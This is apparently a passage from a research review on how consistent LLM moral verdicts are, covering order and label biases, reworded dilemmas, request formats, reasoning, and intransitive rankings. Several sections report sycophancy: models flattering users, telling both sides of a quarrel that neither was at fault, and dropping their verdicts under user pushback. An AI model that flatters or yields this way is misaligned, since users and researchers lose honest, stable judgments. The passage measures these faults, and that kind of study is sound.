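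Oh and Demberg also found that the groups' characteristics were unevenly distributed between the two labels in the scenarios Takemoto generated. If, for example, the younger group survives under Case 1 in 70% of the scenarios about age, a model that always answers "Case 1" will spare the young 70% of the time, even though age had no influence on its answer. When Oh and Demberg regenerated the scenarios with an even distribution, some models no longer showed significant preferences on several characteristics.

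They describe those choices as random, but the figures alone can't establish that. If Case 1 spares the young in half the scenarios, a model that always answers "Case 1" also spares them half the time. Its choices would look random with respect to age, even though they are completely predictable from the label.

The models in both studies are old. Takemoto tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. Oh and Demberg used the smallest of these for the replication, and it failed to choose clearly between the cases in a fifth of its replies. The results are good evidence that Takemoto's findings were fragile, but they don't show how large such effects are in current models.

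### Why close cases flip

A label or position matters because everything in the prompt contributes to the answer probabilities. If the model has a general tendency to answer "A", or to pick whatever came last, that tendency combines with its preference for the content of the option. A simple way to describe this uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of choosing an option divided by the probability of not choosing it:

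log-odds when the option comes first = c + b

log-odds when the option comes second = c − b

Here c is the model's preference for an option's content and b is its preference for the first position. When c is much larger than b, the model chooses the same option in both orders. When c is smaller than b, the model is more likely to choose whichever option comes first, in either order.

In an invented example, a model chooses between "acceptable" and "wrong", and its position bias triples the odds that it picks the first option. The table's four rows are cases ranging from one where the model is undecided to one where it is nearly certain. The last column compares one answer from each order of the options.

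| Chance of "acceptable" without the pull | When it comes first | When it comes second | Average of both orders | Flip rate between orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 25% | 50% | 62.5% |
| 60% | 82% | 33% | 58% | 61% |
| 90% | 96% | 75% | 86% | 27% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 97% | 98% | 3% |

The pull is equally strong in every row, but the flip rate ranges from 3% to more than 60%. At temperature zero, the model would always reverse its verdict in the two closest cases and never in the other two, because a pull that triples the odds can overturn only a preference weaker than three to one. Randomness also contributes to the flip rates. In the undecided case, two runs with the same order would disagree 37.5% of the time.

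Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, found this pattern in recent models. The study put 20 established moral dilemmas to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, some of them at several levels of reasoning, in about 1.35 million separate requests. Huang first measured how strongly each model favoured one course of action by having it rate both courses on numerical scales, without any yes-or-no question. Opposite wordings usually led to the same verdict when the ratings clearly favoured one course, but when the ratings were nearly tied, the verdicts differed widely between the wordings, and in a consistent direction.

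Oh and Demberg report that models were accurate across different prompts when the scenario contained no real dilemma, which fits the same account. A low flip rate on easy questions is therefore weak evidence that a model resists these biases. Huang gives the example of Gemini 3 Flash, which had large fitted biases towards one word and one position. They looked small on average, partly because the model's ratings were close to a tie on only three of the dilemmas, so the biases had few chances to change a verdict. GPT-5.4 mini showed hardly any bias even though it was near a tie on 17 of 18 dilemmas.

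### What averaging over both orders repairs

The usual remedy is to ask every question in both orders and average the answers. In the invented example, the average is above 50% exactly when the model prefers the content of "acceptable", so the first position no longer has a systematic advantage. Averaging would also have kept the uneven distribution of the groups from skewing Takemoto's results. The average still differs slightly from the preference the model would have had without the pull toward the first position, since the 90% case comes out at 86%.

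In 2021, Zhao and colleagues proposed a related correction, which measures how strongly the model favours each answer when the question has no content and then subtracts that tendency. Neither method helps a user who asks once and gets an answer that already includes the bias.

Averaging a model's scores over both option orders can also hide a bias toward one position. An undecided model averages 50%, and so does one that always picks the first option. The gap between a model's scores in the two orders distinguishes these cases, so a careful study reports it along with the average.

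For yes-or-no questions, reversing the printed order isn't enough, because the word itself can have a pull. Huang therefore asked whether the model approved of a course and whether it opposed it, each with "yes" printed first and with "no" printed first. Let D₁ be the yes-no bias with "yes" first and D₂ the bias with "no" first, counting a lean towards "yes" as positive. Then

pull of the word = (D₁ + D₂) / 2

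pull of the position = (D₁ − D₂) / 2

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, D₁ was −91 points, meaning the model was 91 points less likely to endorse a course of action when "yes" stood for it than when "no" did. Huang attributes −70 points to the word and −21 to the position, which implies a D₂ of −49. Averaging over the printed orders would have left most of the bias. Some of this model's answers were unusable, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the bias is far larger than any that 404 Media reports for 2024 models. Turning on reasoning reduced the bias by 70 points.

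Some biases remain even after this more thorough balancing. Huang also replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied which label stood for which verdict and which came first. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning then had a 42-point bias towards affirming whatever the question asked. It tended to approve when Huang asked about approval and to oppose when he asked about opposition. With ordinary yes-or-no questions, its bias was only −8 points, within the range of chance. In those questions, a bias against the word "yes" may cancel the bias towards affirming.

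Huang regards this as a fault that standard tests miss. It hardly affects a user who asks a yes-or-no question, because the two biases offset each other, but it matters a great deal to a company that tests a model with "yes" and "no" and then uses the labels A and B in its own software.

Newer and larger models were not reliably less biased. In the yes-or-no test, the Claude models' sizeable position pulls were all towards the option printed last, while both Gemini models favoured the one printed first. Claude Haiku 4.5 also favoured the option printed last when it compared summaries in *BayesJudge*. With other labels, the direction of the position pull sometimes reversed. Reasoning generally shrank the largest biases, but in Claude Sonnet 4.6 it removed the position pull and left the word pull. Huang examined many components without adjusting for the number of tests, so some of the small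 ones may be due to chance, but the large ones are not.

*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) has no new human data either. To make the answers comparable, it gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet exactly the wording, options and scale that people had seen, and it examined position and label preferences only in supplementary tests. Using the same format for both is fair only if the format influences people and models equally. Cheung and colleagues' results suggest that it does not for yes-or-no questions.

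### Two recent models as judges

Order still affects recent models' judgments when they compare long texts. In October 2026, Ma, Liu and colleagues, in *Distill, Debate, Discover*, had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 judge research proposals that four AI systems had written on 100 topics in language processing. The judges compared 600 pairs of proposals on each of five criteria, saw each pair in both orders, and could declare a tie. The flip rates below are for proposals by systems that could search current papers. The rates were similar in a second setting with a fixed collection of papers.

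| Criterion | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 10.5% | 11.8% |
| Significance | 16.8% | 26.7% |
| Feasibility | 7.8% | 17.7% |
| Clarity | 8.8% | 25.8% |
| Expected effectiveness | 9.5% | 14.0% |
| Average | 10.7% | 19.2% |

These rates include changes from a win to a tie. Ma and colleagues did not run the same order twice, so some of the flips may be noise. The rates also don't show whether either judge favoured one position. Claude Opus 4.8's average is close to people's flip rate on the controversial kidney choices, but the similarity means little because choosing a patient is a very different task from comparing two research proposals.

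Two researchers in language processing also ranked the proposals on ten of the topics. They gave exactly the same verdict on 44.0% of 150 comparisons, while the two models did so on 82.0%. This gap probably overstates the difference in consistency, because one expert declared ties in 30% to 83% of comparisons, depending on the criterion, while the other expert and the models did so in at most 17%. On clarity, the experts gave the same verdict in only 20% of comparisons, but they never preferred opposite proposals.

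Ma and colleagues therefore also counted how often two judges preferred opposite proposals. The experts did so in 10.0% of comparisons and the models in 6.7%, a difference well within the margin of error. Most of the apparent gap between experts and models comes from how readily one person called two proposals equal.

Even that comparison slightly favours the models. Ma and colleagues combined each model's verdicts from both orders and recorded a tie when the two orders gave opposite winners, so a complete reversal could no longer count as a conflict with another judge. The experts ranked each set of proposals only once, in a random order, so the study can't show whether a different order would have changed their rankings.

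## How the case is told and how the verdict is requested

People who ask a chatbot whether it was wrong to read a partner's messages usually tell a story, choosing where it starts, what to leave out and how guilty to sound. The software around the model determines other things, such as whether the model must pick a verdict from a list or can give advice instead. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, cited earlier for their noise floor, varied both how the story was told and how the verdict was requested, using the same collection of dilemmas.

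GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B judged 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers who was in the wrong. The posts were at least 1,000 characters long and dated from early 2025, so that few of them would be in the models' training text. For each post, the models chose one of the forum's five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or there isn't enough information.

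Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then edited every post in 11 ways. Three surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one, such as the weather. Six edits added a persuasive sentence that made the narrator look better or worse. The last two rewrote the narration. Two reviewers checked 100 edited posts and agreed that all kept the core conflict, though one noticed unintended changes in 8% and the other in 19%.

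| Model | Noise floor | Surface edits | Persuasive sentences | Rewritten narration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% |
| Average | 8.3% | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% |

The study counted the noise floors differently from the other columns, which makes them look high by comparison. The effect of the persuasive sentences therefore probably exceeded the noise by more than the averages suggest.

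### Rewriting the narration

The 24.3% is the average for two different rewrites. One told the story in the third person and called the narrator "the main person", which changed 27.3% of verdicts. The other kept the first-person narrator and only removed references to Reddit and its slang, so "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" became "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?" This version still changed 21.3% of verdicts, so most of the instability appears even when the narrator stays the same.

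Both rewrites also came with new verdict labels. Forum users judge whether somebody is an "asshole", which is partly a question about character, and a person can be slightly at fault without being one. The slang may matter too, because posts on the forum usually end with the narrator cleared, and a model that has learned this may be more lenient when it recognises the forum's style. The results fit that guess: 1,852 of the changed verdicts turned against the narrator and 1,254 in the narrator's favour. To isolate the effect of the narrator, a study would have to keep the labels and vocabulary fixed and change only "I" to "she".

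Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich found that philosophers' verdicts also depend on whether they or somebody else would be acting. But nobody has given people these rewritten posts, so we can't say whether a human reader's flip rate would be above or below 24.3%.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva warn that a third-person telling also makes the models explain their verdicts with more authority, but the effect they measured is tiny. The number of confident words minus hesitant ones rose by 0.082 per 100 words, and the explanations averaged about 90 words. That comes to one more confident word, such as "clearly", or one fewer hesitant word, such as "perhaps", in every 13 explanations.

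Edits changed verdicts most often in dilemmas where a model's verdict already varied from run to run. When a model's repeated verdicts were almost unanimous (a normalized entropy of 0.05), an edit had a 15% to 25% chance of changing the verdict, depending on the model. At an entropy of 0.4, the chance was 35% to 55%. This fits the previous section's account of close cases, in which a slight influence can overturn only a weak preference.

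Verdicts that blamed everyone or no one flipped most often, but the exact rates are uncertain. For "no one at fault", the paper gives 30.2% in one place and 54.0% in two others. The higher figure comes from a set of four rates that is inconsistent with the overall flip rate of 12.4%. In that set, verdicts against the other party, which made up 55.6% of all verdicts, flipped 8.9% of the time. Even if all the remaining verdicts flipped at the lowest of the other three rates, 29.8%, the overall rate would be about 18%.

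### Sentences that plead a case

A narrator who writes "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" gives the reader evidence that may justify a harsher verdict. "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" is weaker evidence, because we don't know what those people heard. "I don't think I did anything wrong here" adds no information about what happened. A good judge would react more to the first sentence than to the last, but the flip rates were similar, at 12.1%, 11.6% and 11.0% respectively.

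The sentences did shift verdicts in different directions. Reporting other people's criticism raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. Self-defence, though meant to clear the narrator, also raised it, by 1.9 points. Across all three edits meant to help, 1,404 verdicts turned against the narrator and 938 turned in the narrator's favour. We would not expect this of models that simply agree with the user.

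In one post, the narrator's girlfriend has often had severe anxiety after drinking caffeine. While he is making tea, she asks for an Earl Grey. He asks whether she is sure and tries to nudge her to change her mind. She is upset because she feels judged and now thinks she couldn't turn to him if the tea made her anxious. He closes by asking whether he was wrong to question her decision. Three of the four models answered that no one was at fault, and the fourth blamed the girlfriend.

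The edit replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." Three of the models then switched from blaming no one to blaming him. Claude called his behaviour "paternalistic", and DeepSeek wrote that he had overstepped by trying to influence her decision.

The man's failure to see anything to regret after upsetting his girlfriend could justify the change, since attitude is part of what the forum judges. But Claude and DeepSeek criticised the nudge itself, which he had described in the same words in the original post. The case is also extreme, and was chosen to show how a verdict can flip.

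### Explanation first, verdict first or free advice

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva next kept the posts the same and changed how they requested the verdict. In the standard format, the model gave its verdict and then a paragraph of explanation. A second format reversed that order. A third moved the instructions into the system prompt, which holds the instructions a developer gives a model before the user's message. In a fourth, the model received only the post and could reply in any form. The table shows how often the verdict differed from the standard format's, based on 100 unedited posts.

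| Model | Explanation first | Instructions in the system prompt | Free-form advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 30% | 21% | 69% |
| Average | 22.8% | 22.5% | 55.0% |

GPT-4.1 had the lowest noise floor of the four models, so it would have seemed the most dependable in a test that only repeated prompts. But its verdict changed in 39% of cases when the instructions were moved. The move may not account for all of the change. The paper describes the instructions as identical, but in its printed prompts, the system-prompt version has shorter definitions of the verdicts.

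When a model explains its reasoning before giving a verdict, the verdict depends on the considerations it has just written down as well as on the story. The share of verdicts blaming only one side fell slightly, from 71.0% to 67.2%, when the explanation came first. Writing a paragraph that considers both parties probably makes a divided verdict more likely. It is harder to say whether such a verdict is also better, since there is no answer key to check it against.

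Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the format of the request matters more than any edit to the story, but they tested the two on different mixtures of cases. They edited all 2,939 posts, and tested the formats on equal numbers of posts that GPT-4.1 had given each of the four main verdicts. The balanced sample has a smaller share of cases in which the other party is to blame, and verdicts in those cases are the most stable. Across all four formats, the verdict changed at least once in 40.5% of those cases and in about 80% of the others. The overall rate of change is therefore about 71% in the balanced sample, but would be about 58% with the usual mixture of verdicts.

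If the same correction applies to the individual columns, the first two averages fall to about 19%, which is still well above the noise but below the 24.3% for rewritten narration. With this rough correction, the two kinds of change look about equally important.

### Why free advice blames the narrator less

The 55.0% flip rate for free-form advice is nearly useless as a measure of how often the models' judgments changed, because it depends on how well another model, GPT-4.1-mini, sorted the replies into the five verdicts. In a check of 59 replies, two people chose the same verdict 67.8% of the time, while the classifier matched one of them 47.5% of the time and the other 55.9%. A classifier that disagrees with people about half the time could produce a flip rate near 50% even if the advice never contradicted the forced verdict.

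Labels were much more reliable when the two people and the classifier judged only whether a reply put any blame on the narrator. The two people agreed 88.7% of the time, and the classifier's kappa with them was between 0.79 and 0.90. By this measure, switching from the standard format to free advice removed all blame from the narrator in 775 cases and introduced blame in 100.

The share of replies that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. The classifier found no verdict in 21.0% of the free replies, and it used that category more readily than people did. Even if all of those replies had blamed the narrator, the total would be only 30.2%, so the share did fall, though by an uncertain amount.

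The likely reason is that the bare post doesn't require the model to pass judgment. The standard prompt describes the model as "a tool for evaluating moral dilemmas" and demands a label. Without that prompt, the models mostly offered sympathy and practical suggestions, as chatbots learn to do in fine-tuning. A reply such as "next time, talk to her before you look at her phone" only hints at criticism, which a forced choice would turn into a full verdict.

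A model that only hints at blame in its advice but condemns the narrator when it must choose a label hasn't necessarily contradicted itself. The difference still matters when researchers use forced choices to predict what users will hear. A test with five labels would suggest that these models tell more than a third of narrators in the balanced sample that they alone were at fault, but the models rarely say this in the advice a user would read.

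### Whether reasoning steadies the verdict

A long chain of reasoning might make verdicts depend less on the format, if they depend on it because the model answers too quickly. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran four reasoning models on 1,200 posts, most of them edited. They report that 19.4% of verdicts flipped and treat this as sensitivity to the format. But they break the figure down by type of edit to the story, so it probably measures the effect of the edits. Their comparison of the three forced-choice formats is more useful for judging the effect of format.

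| Models compared | Same verdict in all three formats, with reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking on or off | 69.2% | 67.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3 | 61.3% | 58.6% |
| QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5 72B | 64.0% | 59.6% |
| o3-mini and GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 58.9% |

In the first two rows, which compare models with the same base, reasoning hardly helped. The gain in the last row is much larger, but o3-mini and GPT-4.1 differ in more than reasoning. Reasoning may have helped so little because the models often took a side early. They did so within the first third of the analysis in 58% of the reasoning texts, as counted by another model that agreed well with human readers. If the format had already influenced that choice, the models may have used the rest of their reasoning only to defend it.

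Results from 2026 are mixed. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) tested OpenAI models on two versions of the trolley problem: pulling a lever to divert the trolley, and pushing a person off a footbridge to stop it. Some prompts only named the dilemma and asked "Should I?", others described it, and others asked whether the act was morally permissible. The table shows how often each model said "yes" in 100 requests. The last two models are reasoning models.

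| Model | Lever: named | Lever: described | Lever: permissible? | Footbridge: named | Footbridge: described | Footbridge: permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 100% | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2% | 71% | 53% |
| o3 | 86% | 94% | 97% | 5% | 43% | 9% |

Across prompts, the reasoning models' responses were steady in the lever case but not in the footbridge case, while GPT-4o showed the reverse pattern. Refusals explain much of this. GPT-4o refused or gave no clear answer to 69% of the requests that named the lever case without describing it, and o3-mini refused 86% of the requests that only named the footbridge case but none that described it. The prompts therefore changed whether a model answered as well as which answer it gave.

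The wordings aren't fully equivalent either, since someone can think an act is permissible without recommending it. Differences in wording also can't explain why GPT-4o answered "yes" to the same lever prompt 30% of the time on 5 March but 14% nine days later, when both runs used the same dated release.

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five newer model families with reasoning switched on and off. Paraphrasing made little difference in either mode. Every model gave matching verdicts on nine or ten of the ten paraphrase pairs, though a test this small would have missed a modest effect of reasoning. Reasoning did make verdicts more consistent when the researchers changed demographic details of the people in a story. On a measure of how much verdicts varied with those details, DeepSeek-V3.1's score fell from 0.30 to 0.10 and GPT-5.5's from 0.20 to 0.10.

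*Think Before You Lie* (2026) suggests why reasoning sometimes makes a model more consistent. In everyday dilemmas where a model could recommend honesty or deception, honest recommendations mostly stayed the same after a paraphrase, while deceptive ones often flipped to honest. The paper proposes that reasoning acts a little like a series of small disturbances, which dislodge a fragile answer but leave a stable one in place. If that is right, reasoning should help when one answer is much more stable than the other, but do little in evenly balanced cases, where the verdict is most likely to depend on the format.

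Reasoning has corrected some specific faults. In Huang's study, it removed most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's yes-no bias. But the evidence doesn't show that reasoning generally fixes models' sensitivity to how someone tells a story or asks for a verdict.

### Details that may rightly change the verdict

A judge who considered only the act itself would be consistent but often wrong, because circumstances can matter morally. Most people would not smuggle an illegal medicine for a stranger, but many would do it for their own child. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) uses this example to introduce a test of how morally relevant details affect the judgments of 22 models and 132 people.

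Sauter and Schirmer started from MoralChoice, a set of dilemmas that Scherrer and colleagues published in 2023. Each dilemma offers two actions, one of which breaks a moral rule, such as "Do not kill", to achieve some good. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. Sauter and Schirmer used 302 of the 680 dilemmas that Scherrer and colleagues had classed as highly ambiguous, and had GPT-4o write up to three variations of each. One variation stated the benefit of breaking the rule, for instance "to prevent greater loss of life". Another described the victims' suffering vividly. The third replaced strangers with people close to the person deciding, so that the hostages became "your family".

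For each version, they estimated the probability p that a model chooses to break the rule. They asked 60 times at temperature 1, using three forms of the question, both orders of the options and ten repetitions of each, so that the preferences for labels and positions described earlier would largely average out. The effect of the added context is then

shift = p(break the rule, with the added context) − p(break the rule, original version)

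Each probability comes from sixty answers and has a margin of error of up to 13 percentage points, so the result for a single dilemma is weak evidence. The averages for each kind of context are more reliable because they cover between 138 and 269 dilemmas.

In the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models typically chose to keep the rule. Nearly all models became more willing to break it when given the added context, most by 5 to 15 points. Models that were strict at the start shifted about as much as the others. Newer OpenAI and Anthropic models shifted less than their predecessors, while newer Llama and DeepSeek models shifted more. Turning reasoning on made little difference.

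People's judgments shifted by about as much as the models' did, but different details had the largest effects. In the survey, covering 20 of the dilemmas, people's willingness to break the rule rose by 12.2 points when the victims were close to the decider, 10.5 points when the text described their suffering, and 8.3 points when it spelled out the benefit. For the models on average, spelling out the benefit had the largest effect and closeness the smallest, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among those that reacted more to suffering and closeness.

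Each participant saw only one version of each dilemma, so we can't tell from the human figures how many individuals would have changed their answer. Sauter and Schirmer also tested whether the dilemmas where context shifted people's answers most were the ones where it shifted each model's answers most. Many of the correlations they report are below 0.45, which could arise by chance with 20 dilemmas. The survey is good evidence that people respond to context, but it is too small to rank models by how closely their responses resemble people's.

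It isn't obvious which of these shifts are inconsistent. Making the hostages the decider's family changes the facts, and many moral traditions hold that we owe our families more than strangers. But a strict utilitarian, who counts everybody's welfare equally, would call that shift a mistake. Spelling out a benefit that the original already implied adds the least new information, so a shift there looks most like the framing effects that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in philosophers. The models reacted most, on average, to this kind of change, which on that view should have mattered least. But a reader may have overlooked the implied benefit, and would then have good reason to reconsider once it was spelled out.

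### Siding with whoever asks

The judgment of who was in the wrong in a conflict shouldn't depend on which side describes it, as long as both give the same facts. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ELEPHANT*, a study of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. They collected 1,591 posts in which the Reddit forum had cleared the narrator, and had GPT-4o retell each from the other party's side.

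In one pair of stories, a 15-year-old is angry at their mother for going out for drinks without making dinner. The mother narrates the other version and asks whether she was wrong to go out. The models could answer only that the narrator was or wasn't at fault. Across 11 models, both parties were cleared in 48% of pairs.

Cheng and colleagues write that people would side with only one party, whatever their moral outlook. This is an assumption, because they didn't show both versions to the same people, and the forum's readers voted only on the original posts. Someone who hears a friend's side of a quarrel and, days later, a stranger's account of a similar one might well decide that neither was at fault.

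The score also doesn't distinguish between favouring the person asking and being lenient towards everybody. A model that ignored the story and answered "not at fault" at random 69% of the time would also clear both parties in 48% of pairs, because 0.69 × 0.69 is about 0.48. To separate the two faults, a researcher could have an outsider tell the same story and ask about each party in turn.

GPT-4o's retellings were also imperfect. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a five-week course project, found in an audit that 52% of them had lost important details. If the retelling leaves out what the mother did wrong, clearing her is reasonable. When Wang kept only the faithful pairs, the measured rate fell by 13 percentage points but remained substantial. The rate was 49% for DeepSeek R1, the reasoning model, and 66% for DeepSeek V3. R1's advantage over V3 was much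 larger here than across formats, which fits the idea that reasoning helps with some faults and not others.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the test on 1,000 of the pairs with newer chatbots. They asked each model through both the developer interface, which most researchers use to test models, and the public chat application. The table shows how often each model cleared both parties.

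| Model | Developers' interface | Chat application |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

For three of the four models, double-siding was about twice as common in the application that ordinary users see as in the developers' interface that researchers use. The applications add instructions and other features that outsiders can't see, and the study couldn't determine which of them made the difference. Klem and Peters suggest that DeepSeek's reversal of this pattern may partly reflect a Chinese emphasis on social harmony. That seems doubtful, because the same company provides both routes to the model and one of them produced the highest rate in the study. Randomness doesn't explain the reversal either, since DeepSeek's rate through the developers' interface was even higher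 at temperature zero, at 88.9%.

Klem and Peters also ran every pair three times in the chat applications. In 91.4% of cases, all three runs agreed on whether the model cleared both parties. In the other 8.6%, one run differed from the other two, so two of the three possible comparisons between runs conflicted. The flip rate between two runs was therefore 5.7%, or two thirds of 8.6%. Asking again would rarely have revealed that a model was telling both sides of a quarrel that they had done nothing wrong.

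Cheng and colleagues measured a looser kind of agreement by comparing models' and people's replies to open questions about personal problems. Models affirmed the user's feelings in 72% of replies, compared with 22% for people. They accepted the user's description of the problem without challenge in 88% of replies, compared with 60% for people. These figures show that models are more agreeable than people who answer strangers' questions, but not how often either would contradict themselves.

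### When the user disputes the verdict

A user who dislikes a verdict can object and ask again in the same conversation. Klem and Peters cite a 2025 test called SycEval, in which models replaced their first answer with the user's in 58.2% of cases. A model should change its answer when the user corrects a mistake, so we can't tell from that figure alone whether the models did anything wrong. A useful test has to count changes from right to wrong separately from corrections.

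Moral verdicts have no such answer key, so a change of verdict has to be judged by the content of the objection that prompted it. *Jagged Judges* (2026) builds its test of model judges around this distinction. It first measures a noise floor by running the same case ten times, adding meaningless characters to the prompt and swapping the order of the two arguments. It then challenges the verdict with mild doubt, a counterargument, a claim of expert authority, or an invented consensus. Further tests keep up the pressure for ten turns, and in one of them a second model adapts its arguments to the judge's replies.

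Only the counterargument necessarily gives a reason connected with the case. A judge that yields to it may have learned something, while one that yields to "Are you sure?" has learned at most that somebody disagrees. An expert's disagreement would be evidence, but the judge can't check that an expert actually disagrees. If a judge yields about as often to mild doubt as to a good argument, it is probably responding to the disagreement rather than the reasons.

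None of these studies put the same objections to people, so we can't say whether models give way more easily than people do. A fair comparison would ask people for a verdict on a dilemma, have an interviewer express doubt or argue against it, and then ask for the verdict again. It would also need a control group that is asked twice without being contradicted, so that the ordinary wavering Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found isn't counted as giving in.

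## Whether answers to different questions fit together

A model's answers to related moral questions can't easily prove that it contradicts itself, as the euthanasia questions in Moore and colleagues' study showed. Transitivity is easier to test because it doesn't depend on anyone's values. Someone who thinks A is worse than B and B is worse than C should also think A is worse than C.

Suppose a judge compares three minor wrongs, two at a time: a staff member interrupts the mayor's speech by talking loudly, a boy tells a woman that she looks just like her overweight bulldog, and a former US general says publicly that he would never buy an American product. The judge finds the interruption worse than the insult, the insult worse than the general's remark, and the general's remark worse than the interruption. These verdicts form a cycle, so no ranking of the three wrongs fits all of them.

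*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a cycle among exactly these three cases in both GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. The researchers tested five models on one-sentence cases from *Moral foundations vignettes* (Clifford, Iyengar and colleagues, 2015). Each set had seven cases, one for each principle violated: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each of the 21 pairs in a set, the model was asked to give the number of the morally worse case. The researchers read the probabilities of "1" and "2" directly, so random sampling did not affect the results. Each model judged six sets of differing severity, each in two presentation orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total.

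### Three tests for a ranking

A model can lean towards a ranking without following it every time, so Wasson and colleagues applied three standards. The weak test requires a single ranking such that, for every pair of wrongs, the model picks the higher-ranked one at least half the time. The strict test raises this to nine times in ten. The mixture test lets the model have several rankings and draw one at random for each choice.

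A mixture can produce a cycle even though every ranking in it is transitive. If a model uses the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB a third of the time each, it will judge A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, each with a probability of two thirds. It fails the weak test and passes the mixture test. But a mixture can't produce every pattern. If the model always judges A worse than B and always judges B worse than C, every ranking it uses must put A above C. More generally,

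P(A worse than C) ≥ P(A worse than B) + P(B worse than C) − 1

A model that chooses A over B with 99% probability, B over C with 99% and A over C with 60% clearly ranks them A, B, C. It still fails the mixture test, because a mixture of rankings that gave the first two probabilities would put A over C at least 98% of the time. With seven cases, meeting this condition for every three cases doesn't guarantee that a suitable mixture exists, so the researchers had a computer check whether any mixture of the 5,040 possible rankings reproduced the model's choices.

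The table shows how many choice sets each model passed out of its 12. The last column counts the sets of cases whose ranking (or list of cycles, if there was no ranking) stayed the same when the two cases in every pair swapped places.

| Model | Weak test | Strict test | Mixture test | Same result in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 3 of 6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 1 of 6 |
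| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | 0 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 of 6 |
| All five | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 | 4 of 30 |

The models' preferences were far from random. Only 0.24% of the roughly 2.1 million ways to decide 21 pairs form a ranking, so a judge that tossed a coin for each pair would almost never pass the weak test.

### Rankings that reverse with the order

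Swapping the order of the cases changed the ranking or the cycles in 26 of 30 comparisons, but a trivial change counts the same as a complete reversal here. GPT-5.2 had a ranking in both orders for five of the six sets, and only 4 of its 105 pairwise preferences in those sets (about 4%) flipped.

Gemini 2.5 Flash was much less steady. In one set of seven wrongs, it ranked a man whipping his pony as the worst and a coach celebrating with the opposing team as the least bad. After the swap, it ranked the coach as the worst and the man as the least bad, and 20 of its 21 preferences had flipped. Both rankings were transitive, so both passed the weak test.

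Passing the tests with the cases shown in only one order is therefore weak evidence that a model has moral priorities. If the cases in every pair followed the order of one fixed list, a model that always picked the first case would pass all three tests, because its choices would reproduce that order.

Only two of the four results that stayed the same after the swap were rankings, both from GPT-5.2. The other two were the cycle described above, which GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek each showed in both orders. Neither chance nor position explains the cycle, since two models share it and it persists after the swap. Perhaps each pair makes a different feature of the cases stand out, so the judge in effect applies a different standard each time.

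Wasson and colleagues tested only judgments that models made without reasoning first. They measured the probabilities of the first word of each answer, and they switched reasoning off because they couldn't get comparable probabilities after a model had reasoned. Reasoning might make rankings steadier, but this experiment can't show whether it does. They also note that the first word doesn't always match the answer a model gives when it writes freely. They had to leave out Claude because its developer doesn't release these probabilities.

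### How averaging can create a ranking

Researchers often average a model's answers over many questions before describing its values. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 choice sets, every model except Llama 4 Maverick passed both the weak test and the mixture test. Gemini 2.5 Flash's averaged choices passed the mixture test, although it had failed the test in all 12 individual sets. The four models' averaged rankings were nearly identical, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad.

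An invented example shows how this can happen. The percentages are the probabilities of judging the first case worse than the second.

| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 90% | 90% | 40% | cycle |
| Set 2 | 40% | 40% | 90% | cycle in the opposite direction |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% | ranking: A, B, C |

Neither set contains a ranking or passes the mixture test, but their average passes both the mixture test and the weak test. Averaging sets that pass the mixture test always produces a set that passes it, so on this test averaging can only make a model look more orderly. On the weak test, averaging can also destroy a ranking.

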